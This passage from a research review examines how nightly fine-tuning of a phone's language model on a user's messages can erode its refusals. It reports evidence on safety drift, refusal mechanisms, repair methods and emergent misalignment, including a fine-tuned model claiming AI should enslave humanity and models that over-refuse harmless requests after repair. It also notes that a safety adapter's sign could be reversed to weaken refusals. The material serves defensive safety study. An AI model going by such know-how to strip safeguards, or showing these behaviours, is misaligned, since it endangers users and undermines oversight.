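None of the studies cited here compares nightly with occasional retraining for the same users. LaMP experiments usually train once on a person's whole history and then test. The eight-hour Android experiment described earlier continued from the previous night's adapter, but it compared phone training with desktop training. asaptf's seven-night demonstration did not include monthly retraining for comparison.

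The results on history length suggest that one night's data matters less as the history grows. If the plumber produces thirty useful pairs a day, the second night doubles her history. By the hundredth night she has 3,000 pairs, and another night adds 1%. Nightly training might be worth it in the first few weeks or after she changes how she works, and weekly or monthly updates might be enough the rest of the time.

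Even a little fresh data can help, but retrieval may be enough to get that benefit. In one of Salemi and colleagues' original film-tagging tests, a small fine-tuned model got 50.6% right with no personal record in its prompt. Adding the person's most recent record raised this to 54.9%, slightly better than adding the most similar one. A phone could add a new record to the prompt within seconds of the person choosing a tag.

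A useful trial would give two groups of users the same retrieval system but retrain one group's adapters every night and the other's every month, then compare how often each group had to correct the next day's drafts.

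## Why can harmless personal data weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless examples can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusing seems to depend on the first few words of the model's reply and on a small number of directions in the weights. Ordinary training can disturb both while leaving most other skills intact. The main studies of this effect trained models on general instructions, code or professional documents, not on one real person's messages, so the size of the risk from nightly personal training is unknown.

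In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, although the data contained nothing harmful.

The plumber may never ask her phone for anything dangerous. But other people may borrow it, and the model also reads messages from strangers.

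### How many refusals do small models lose?

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They trained LoRA adapters for four models, with one pass through each harmless dataset, and measured refusals on seven public sets of harmful requests. The table shows the average share of requests each model refused.

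| Model | Before training | After maths | After code | After Dolly | After medical data | After legal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% | not tested | not tested |

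Training on Dolly seriously damaged all four models. Of these datasets, Dolly is probably the closest to a phone assistant's work, since it consists of varied requests with direct answers. Training on code took the smaller Llama model down to 13.6% but hardly affected Qwen3, so a vendor can't predict the loss from the type of data alone.

The training recipe must matter too. Maths training did little harm in these tests, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that it caused a substantial loss of safety, including in the same Llama model with 8 billion weights. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to sort news articles and saw almost no change in safety. The model gave harmful answers to 7% of one set of test prompts before training and 8% afterwards.

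The loss can also happen quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that answered almost no harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model answered 85.7% of harmful requests. The plumber's phone would collect 100 examples in four days. But LoRA reduced this early collapse, and its protection weakened only with more data.

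Seth and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model with 3 billion weights on data from 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, the training data most like private messages. The model's refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

General safety tests can miss some damage. When the same team trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The plumber's adapter could develop a similar fault if it learned which customers get a discount, and questions about weapons and drugs wouldn't reveal it.

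Retrieval doesn't avoid the problem entirely. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that put harmless personal memories in the prompt without changing the weights. In most categories, these assistants complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without memories. Systems that retrieved detailed past events did worst, and one that stored more abstract memories lost the least safety.

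### Why one safety test isn't enough

Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data can differ noticeably in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Harmful answers increased substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

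The same model can also answer the same question differently each time, because software normally picks each token partly at random. One fine-tuned model, when asked to insult Asian students, criticised the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another. A phone that runs each test question only once could therefore approve an unsafe adapter by chance.

Test results can also depend on which AI model judges the answers. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) had three models label the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. Relying on a single judge could reverse the conclusion about whether a remedy had helped.

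Han and Takahashi also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 50.9 out of 100 for safety on average, compared with 55.8 for the original. Four versions of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights showed no average loss of safety, but they refused far more harmless requests, and their score for answering such requests fell from 46.4 to 26.3. Some of the developers had deliberately removed refusals or trained on harmful data, so these results don't isolate the effect of harmless training. They do suggest that a phone should check whether a retrained model refuses harmless requests, as well as whether it fails to refuse harmful ones.

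### A refusal depends on its first few words

A model usually starts to refuse within its first five to ten tokens, with words such as "I cannot assist". To find the tokens that matter for refusal, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a Qwen model, one with safety training and one without. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability in replies to harmful requests increased most with safety training. These included "I", "cannot" and "but".

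Artificially raising the scores of those 50 tokens in the version without safety training cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens left it at 35.0%. Completely blocking the 50 tokens raised the share only to 41.5%, so they strongly affect refusals but probably don't fully explain them.

This helps to explain how thirty polite messages about boilers could have an effect. The plumber's replies nearly all start by giving customers what they asked for, and hardly any start with a refusal. Suppose her phone's model starts its answer to a harmful request with "I can't" 90% of the time and "Sure" the other 10%. The difference between their raw scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If training raises the score of "Sure" by 3 relative to "I can't", the new probability of refusing is:

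P("I can't") = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 2.2)) ≈ 0.31

The model now refuses 31% of the time instead of 90%. Once it has written "Sure", the most likely continuation is an answer. Most of its other skills depend less on a single early word, so the same training might barely affect them.

### The weights behind a refusal

Guo and colleagues looked for the weights that control this choice. For each harmful request, they calculated g, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. They combined the gradients into a Fisher matrix:

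F = average of ggᵀ over the requests

For a small change d to the weights, dᵀFd is the average squared change in the log-probability of refusing. Because a few directions have very large values, a small change along one of them can have a large effect on refusal.

Before the researchers gave the original model their own safety training, the single strongest direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After safety training and then training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science in a similar test. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

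The fine-tuned model still seems to recognise a harmful request. When the researchers decoded its intermediate layers into words, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying had become stronger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process sound, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the detection of harm intact. Guo and colleagues also halved harmful answers by starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights. These results suggest that repairing a model may be much easier than training it to be safe from scratch.

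It is less clear whether a phone could prevent the damage by leaving out risky examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) argues that harmless training gradually moves the weights in directions associated with dangerous behaviour, and it scores each example by its contribution to that movement. A phone could drop the examples with the worst scores. But Guo and colleagues found that examples did about as much damage whether they conflicted most with safety training, conflicted least or were chosen at random. If that holds for personal messages, filtering will help only a little.

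### Which data and settings do the most damage?

Training on answers that differ from what the model would have written seems to be worse for safety. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model with 1 billion weights answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on those answers. Harmful responses increased much less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. Drafts that the plumber sends unchanged should therefore carry little risk. The ones she rewrites carry more, but the model learns her preferences from them.

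Safety may also fade faster when the new data resembles the data used for safety training, according to a finding by Hsiung and others cited in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025). This seems to conflict with the result for self-written answers. Both could be true if safety fades fastest when a familiar kind of request is paired with an unfamiliar answer, but that is a guess.

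The evidence on learning rates is more direct. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selected harmless examples that were especially likely to weaken safety. Harmfulness rose at learning rates above 0.00005 and then levelled off. It was greatest with 50 to 100 of these examples and fell with larger sets, possibly because the extra examples were less damaging. A low learning rate is an easy precaution for a phone, but the model will also learn its owner's habits more slowly.

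Small batches are a possible concern because phones update the adapter after every example (a batch size of one). Three passes through the plumber's thirty pairs would make 90 updates, compared with 9 if each update averaged ten examples. At the same learning rate, 90 updates could move the weights further, and each would reflect the quirks of a single message.

So far the evidence against small batches is weak. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 2 for the news task, and safety barely changed. If batches of one turn out to be harmful, the phone can add up the gradients from several examples before each update. This needs almost no extra memory, because an adapter's gradients are small.

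### Protecting refusals during training

Researchers rarely test remedies in the same way, so it is hard to say which works best. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that over 60% of 24 recent methods were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Many methods are also designed to stop an attacker who slips harmful examples into the training data, and these can be a poor choice when the data is harmless. In the paper's tests on a Llama 2 model, a method called Lisa gave the best protection when 30% of the training examples were harmful. When none were harmful, the model trained with Lisa complied with up to 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 25% for plain LoRA.

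PACT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to hold the model's confidence steady on the 50 safety-related tokens. At each position in a training reply, it compares the new model's probabilities for those tokens with those of a frozen, safety-trained copy. It adds the difference to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + 3 × safety-token loss

The safety-token loss is a KL divergence that gives more weight to the tokens most linked to refusals, so the model can still change its other words freely. PACT also runs the frozen copy without the user's prompt, because a harmful prompt and answer in the training data could make the copy less likely to refuse.

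Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, restricts the adapter's weights instead. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of a safety-trained one to find the directions in which safety training moved them. It then projects the adapter's update onto those directions and removes the rest. If the update were (3, 4) and safety training had moved the weights only along the first axis, the projected update would be (3, 0). The removed part might include much of what the user wanted the model to learn.

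Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the task, followed by the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered.

| Training data | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 10% harmful examples | 81.7% / 94.5% | 73.7% / 44.5% | 80.9% / 29.5% |
| Sentiment, 10% harmful | 95.9% / 95.0% | 92.6% / 95.0% | 92.8% / 20.5% |
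| News topics, 10% harmful | 89.9% / 95.0% | 91.1% / 95.0% | 89.1% / 13.5% |
| News topics, no harmful examples | 90.9% / 8.0% | 89.2% / 8.0% | 88.6% / 6.0% |

PACT is clearly better when some of the data is harmful. The last row is closest to the plumber's case, and there PACT prevented two harmful answers per hundred but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Plain LoRA did so little damage on this task that there was little to fix. Most of PACT's benefit also came from running the frozen copy without the prompt, a step meant to counter harmful training examples. PACT still needs a test on a harmless dataset that does a lot of damage, such as Dolly.

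A phone could probably run PACT. The base model with its adapter switched off can serve as the frozen copy, so the phone wouldn't have to store another model, and the vendor could supply the list of 50 tokens. Two extra forward passes would roughly double the arithmetic, so the plumber's eleven-minute update would take perhaps twenty minutes. Safe LoRA's projection involves no training, but the vendor would have to work out the safety directions and send them to the phone.

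AlignGuard-LoRA, the method from Das and colleagues, makes it costly for training to move the weights in directions that strongly affect safety. They give an example with two directions whose Fisher values are 9 and 1. A change of Δ₁ in one and Δ₂ in the other adds a penalty proportional to:

9Δ₁² + Δ₂²

Moving by 0.1 in the sensitive direction adds 0.09 to the penalty, while the same move in the other direction adds 0.01. Training therefore tends to move the weights in the second direction if both would help with the task. Das and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of safety than with ordinary fine-tuning, and task scores close to those of full fine-tuning. But they tested only one Llama 3 model, partly on a benchmark they built. Calculating the Fisher matrix every night would take too much computation for a phone, though a vendor might calculate it once and ship the sensitive directions.

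*RefusalGuard* is likewise designed to preserve the model's internal structure for refusing. After maths training, it kept much more of the model's original safety than plain LoRA did, with competitive maths scores. All these methods rely on the assumption that safety and useful learning occupy largely separate directions. However, Seth and colleagues cite work by Ponkshe and others that found no clean separation. If the two do overlap, stronger protection will always reduce personalisation to some extent.

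### Repairing the model afterwards

A phone could also train normally and repair the result before using it. SafeTune, the software library from Seth and colleagues, includes many ways to do this. One of the simplest, task arithmetic, adds a fraction α of the weight changes produced by extra safety training:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (extra-safe weights − original weights)

On the medical model described earlier, setting α to 0.2 raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% in 2.9 seconds, and the medical score fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%. SafeMerge, which sets how far to blend in safer weights separately for each layer, also reached 72.0%, with a higher medical score of 53.1%. Neither method fully restored the original model's refusal rate of 87.0%.

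Too large an α can severely damage the model. In another run, full-strength task arithmetic reduced refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. A model can also end up refusing too much. A method that trains the model away from harmful answers raised refusals in the smaller Llama model from 13.6% after code training to 99.1%, above its original 78.1%. Seth and colleagues warn that the refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals are sensible or indiscriminate.

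These repairs take seconds on a server but are awkward on a phone. For a model with 3 billion weights, the full set of safety changes takes up 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a vendor would have to compress it. Also, if the changes were added to the base model, deleting the user's adapter would no longer restore the version the vendor shipped.

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter avoids both problems by storing the repair as a tiny extra adapter. They run the original safety-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is the safety direction v. For certain weight matrices W, the adapter then adds:

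ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the matrix's output that points along v. If the output is (5, 3), v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the new output is (6, 3). The calculation uses only the original model, so a vendor can do it once and send the same adapter to everyone with that model. Finding the direction took one to two minutes on an older data-centre GPU.

On the eight published Llama models, the adapter raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. Their score for answering harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 27.9, so they became slightly more likely to refuse them. Their general ability score didn't change, but these small models scored so low that the test could hardly have detected a loss. Three of the eight did worse on the overall average of safety, cybersecurity, needless refusals and general ability. The score for answering harmless requests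 fell by 7.6 points on larger models, with 27 billion weights.

The Safety Direction Adapter looks like the easiest of these repairs to run on a phone. It needs no training there, and the phone can load it alongside the user's adapter and remove it if it causes trouble. But anyone who obtains it could reverse its sign to weaken refusals. The phone would still have to test the two adapters together, since a repair that works on average can make a particular model worse. It is also unknown whether any of these repairs survives repeated fine-tuning, which nightly retraining would involve.

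## What happens when changes accumulate night after night?

In the experiments so far, a model usually loses more of its safety training after repeated fine-tuning than after a single round, even when it stays good at everything else. Mixing safety examples into each round prevents much of the loss, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. The safety experiments stop at five rounds and train on public datasets, not one person's messages, so nobody knows what a year of nightly updates would do.

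A neural network stores old and new skills in the same weights, so training on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The plumber would soon notice if the model on her phone could no longer add up an invoice, but she might never find out if it stopped refusing dangerous requests, because she doesn't make any.

A model can become much less safe while losing little general knowledge. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a Llama 2 model on medical, legal and coding data in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, but its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so that test alone would have missed almost all of the damage.

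### Do small steps add up?

That depends on whether they point the same way. As a toy calculation, suppose each night's training moves the weights a distance of 0.01, in arbitrary units. If every step has the same direction, the distance after a year is:

365 × 0.01 = 3.65

If each night's direction is random, the steps mostly cancel out and the typical distance is:

√365 × 0.01 ≈ 0.19

A personal model probably falls somewhere between these two extremes. Suppose 0.002 of each night's step always points the same way and the rest is random. After a year, the constant part has moved the model 0.73 and the random part only about 0.19, so even a small consistent change eventually outweighs the random ones.

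The plumber shortens nearly every draft, adds the same fee and agrees to come, so tonight's thirty examples push the adapter in much the same direction as yesterday's. The push should fade as the adapter learns these habits, because examples it already predicts well produce small gradients. But people also change, so an adapter that follows its user will keep changing too. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the histories of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers into five periods. By the last period, the style of the reviews had moved 4.3 times as far from the first period as random variation in the same person's writing would explain, and the style of the researchers' abstracts had moved 2.8 times as far.

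In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) measured this accumulation in a large model that learned seven tasks in a row. Training one adapter on all seven tasks changed the model's internal activations on general maths text by 97%, relative to their original size. Training a new adapter for each task and merging it into the model changed them by 64%. Both changes were still growing at the seventh task. When Wu trained only a built-in lookup table for short word sequences, the change reached 25% after one task and stayed there. This method looks attractive for phones, but it requires a base model that comes with such a table.

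How much safety a model loses depends on which weights change as well as how far they move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

### What happened over five rounds

In each round of the *SafeAnchor* experiment, the model trained on 5,000 examples from a new field, going through them three times. After the main three rounds, the researchers added two more. The safety score combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

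| Training method | Before | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Plain LoRA lost more in each of the first three rounds than in the one before. The loss slowed after that, probably because there was less left to lose.

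SafeAnchor first finds the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect safe answers. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the measured sensitivity. During training, SafeAnchor removes most of each gradient's component along these directions. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the first axis is a safety direction, the strictest version leaves (0, 4). After each round, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and if refusals have fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it briefly trains the model on safety examples.

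After three rounds, the average task score with SafeAnchor was 61.4, slightly below the 62.7 for plain LoRA and well above the 38.2 before training. On a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 without it, while task scores were 63.8 with SafeAnchor and 65.3 without it. But safety still fell by about two points a round with SafeAnchor, and Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that more rounds might use up the directions in which the weights can change without affecting safety.

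### The order of training matters

The decline isn't always this steady. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Both models ended up answering more harmful requests, whatever the order. The share they answered rose on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, and from 5.8% to 33.5% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. In one order, though, the Mistral model's share fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last round.

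Science questions did the most damage at the end of a sequence. When the Llama model trained on them first, it answered 10.4% of harmful requests right after that training. It answered an average of 47.7% when they came last. So a vendor that tests training data on a clean base model may badly underestimate what the same data does to an adapter that has been training for months.

In the sequence closest to the plumber's case, the researchers split 5,000 coding examples into three batches and trained the models on one batch after another. The share of harmful requests answered still rose by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so doing the same kind of work every day does not protect against this change.

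### Two kinds of replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested replay, adding 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. One version trained the model to write these stored responses. Another trained it to match the original model's raw scores for every token in them, which is a form of distillation. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

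| Training method | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

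The harmless requests in this test are deliberately hard to tell from dangerous ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than in everyday use. Still, the stored answers made Mistral refuse five times as many of these requests. Matching the original model's scores mostly preserves its behavior, including its faults. A vendor should probably match the scores of a well-behaved base model, but should fix a badly behaved one before shipping it.

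None of these differences showed up in the task scores. Mistral's score for completing code ended between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, up from 9.8 before training.

Replay needs few examples, at least for a single round. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the first task a model learns and the user's data as the second. They safety-trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned it once on harmless data. With a set of safety examples equal to 5% of the user's data, replay matched the safety-trained model's raw scores.

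| User's data | Harmful requests answered, plain | With replay | Task score, plain | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7 | 18.9 |

At 5%, the plumber's thirty pairs would need one or two safety examples a night. The vendor could ship a few hundred with the phone, and software could rotate through them.

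It is unclear why 10% safety data helped so much less in the *SafeAnchor* experiment. That experiment used a different dataset, and its score also counts truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples may do little to protect.

### Leaving out the riskiest examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried a remedy that needs no safety data. For each example, they calculated the length of the gradient, which shows how hard that example would push the weights. They then trained only on the 20% of examples closest to the median. Three models went through general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. These are averages of tests after the different stages:

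| Model | Harmful requests answered, all examples | Selected examples | Task score, all examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 36.7% | 10.2% | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.2% | 18.3% | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.6% | 6.0% | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Training on less data explains only part of this, since picking examples at random left the rates at 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%. The method requires 51% more computation, which a phone could manage for an eleven-minute update.

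The problem is that it drops examples like the plumber's two-line replies. Bach and colleagues found that long gradients tend to come from short answers where the model would have written something wordy. Kim and Kim's *SPRInG* does nearly the opposite. It trains on the examples that the current adapter predicts worst compared with the base model, as long as they look like normal writing, and this improved imitation of the user by 8% over training on everything. They scored only the writing, so the effect on safety is unknown. The two methods may conflict, since the examples that teach a model most about its owner could also be the ones that weaken its refusals.

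Bach and colleagues also describe earlier work on the "safety basin", the region of weights around a safety-trained model in which it stays safe. Safety drops abruptly at the edge of this region, so a model could pass its tests for months while drifting towards the edge, then fail after an ordinary night of retraining.

### Has replay solved forgetting?

*Guardian Angels*, an essay by the writer Gwern on personal AI models, argues that a little replay and a large enough model have mostly solved catastrophic forgetting. A large model has spare room, so it can store new information without overwriting the old. The essay also warns against local models, so its optimism does not extend to phones.

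The case for replay is strong, even in small models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on about 200,000 examples of a chip-design language. They had the original model generate replay text from only the marker that begins a document. During training, they penalised any change in the model's probabilities on that text. This almost completely prevented the loss of science and general knowledge. A phone could use the same method without access to the vendor's training data.

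The replay method matters, though. When the researchers simply trained the Llama model on another model's data in place of the original data, it forgot more than it did with no replay. The self-written text also resembles web pages, so it probably contains few refusals. Replaying it might preserve the model's knowledge of chemistry but not its tendency to refuse to help with a bomb.

Small models can also run out of capacity to learn. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model with 6 million weights on English and some Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. When the original training was short, the model could improve its Spanish without losing English. After training on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, even with replay. Vendors train small models for a very long time to make them as capable as possible, in some cases on up to 60,000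 tokens per weight. A phone's model may therefore have less spare capacity than its size suggests, although the chip-design result shows that a model with 1 billion weights can still learn a good deal.

The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights forgot far less than one with half a billion. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent link with size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The largest models in its tests forgot little because they had seen few tokens for their size, and with more training they forgot too. If that is right, a larger model mainly delays forgetting, and a model retrained every night on a phone will eventually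 reach the point where it forgets.

*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) covers the most relevant models, three with about 1 billion weights each. The researchers trained a single adapter for each model on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task and no replay. After each task, they measured how far the model's predictions had moved from the original's on a fixed set of prompts. Arithmetic problems caused the largest shift, and Gemma moved more than Llama or Qwen. In some cases, this measure revealed harmful changes that the task scores did not show. The tasks were public datasets, and the measure doesn't cover refusals. The safety of a model this small after many rounds of personal training is still untested.

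### How five rounds compare with a year

A model retrained every night goes through 365 rounds a year. *SafeAnchor* tests at most five rounds, Bach and colleagues test four, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado test three, and *Unforgotten Safety* tests one. Studies of skills use somewhat longer sequences. For example, *UniMem* (2026) tests replay on a stream of tasks divided into blocks of ten.

The gap is smaller when measured by the amount of training. One *SafeAnchor* round trains the model on 15,000 examples, counting repeats. The plumber's phone would train its model on 90 a night, so one round equals about 167 nights, and a year equals about 2.2 rounds. After two rounds with plain LoRA, the safety score had fallen from 91.4 to 61.5.

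That comparison is rough because her phone would run hundreds of small, similar updates instead of a few large, varied ones, and it might use a lower learning rate. The experiments still suggest that a year of ordinary use is enough training to seriously damage an unprotected model, but they can't show whether a remedy that works for five rounds will work for 365.

### When the model trains on its own drafts

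Once the phone drafts most of the plumber's replies, much of its training data will be its own writing. She may send a draft unchanged because it's good, or because she's too busy to edit it. The phone trains on it either way, which makes similar drafts more likely the next day.

If a model trains repeatedly on its own output, its writing becomes less varied and eventually degenerates, a process known as model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. In ten rolls, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and you reweight the die to match the rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Similarly, if one in thirty of the plumber's replies contains a joke, a night with thirty replies has a 36% chance of containing no jokes. One such night won't remove jokes from the adapter, but over many rounds rare phrases tend to disappear first.

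Full collapse seems unlikely on a phone, and a gradual narrowing of style is the more realistic worry. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but keeping enough real data in the mix can prevent or limit it. The plumber supplies new real data whenever she writes or corrects a reply. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a less hopeful view that adding synthetic data to a growing pile of real data only delays collapse. Most of this research replaces or dilutes human text on a large scale, which is quite different from one person editing drafts.

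Her choice of which drafts to send matters too. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes research in which a scoring model selects the output for the next round, so repeated training gradually optimises for whatever scores well. On the phone, a draft she doesn't bother to change is the equivalent of a high-scoring output.

The loop can also make an acceptance test like asaptf's misleading. If yesterday's adapter wrote the replies used in the test, a good result shows only that the model's output is consistent with its own earlier output. The phone should record whether the user wrote, edited or merely accepted each reply, train mainly on replies she wrote or edited, and test only on text she wrote herself. Turning off training wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because *RAG Collapse* found a similar loss of variety in models that retrieve their own writing.

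### Continue from yesterday or start again?

A phone can continue training yesterday's adapter, or delete it and train a new one from the clean base model. Continuing takes little computation, since each run needs only the day's records and some replay. But every accidental change carries over to the next night, along with anything the adapter has learned from records the user has since deleted. To undo what it learned from those records, the phone needs an adapter saved before they arrived. Saving one 35-megabyte adapter a month would take up a manageable 420 megabytes a year, but the phone would also need the later training records to repeat the updates made after that adapter was saved.

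Training a new adapter from scratch discards accidental changes from earlier runs. It also makes deletion simple, because the new adapter isn't trained on deleted records, though replies that an older model drafted may still contain traces of them. However, it doesn't remove bias in the data. If nightly training on a year of the plumber's messages makes the model less likely to refuse, training on them all at once will too. Training time also grows with her history, so a full run soon takes longer than a night.

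Replay complicates deletion under either design, because the phone has to keep old messages to train on them again. Replaying the vendor's safety examples doesn't cause this problem.

A sensible compromise would be to continue training each night and start again once a month from a sample of about 900 stored pairs. The monthly restart would take five to six hours at the speed measured on the iPhone. None of the safety studies above tests this schedule. A change of base model is also a natural time to start again. If the phone instead copies the old adapter's behaviour to the new model, as Chen and colleagues do, it will probably copy the accumulated drift too.

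Whichever design a vendor chooses, it should compare each new adapter with the original model as well as with the previous night's adapter. If the refusal rate drops by a tenth of a percentage point every night, the change is too small to detect from one night to the next, but it adds up to 36.5 points over a year.

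## Can narrow training change a model's whole character?

It can, at least when the training data is bad enough. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad answer sometimes makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This goes further than the loss of refusals described earlier, because the model may suggest something dangerous even to a person who asked an innocent question. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on bad data, and none of the studies cited here used one real person's messages.

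### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. They published the finding in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humanity and that violence was a way to make money quickly.

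The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026). But the researchers had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

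Two controls help to explain the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. In the educational case the assistant had an innocent reason to write insecure code, so the model seems to have learned from the context what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write such code.

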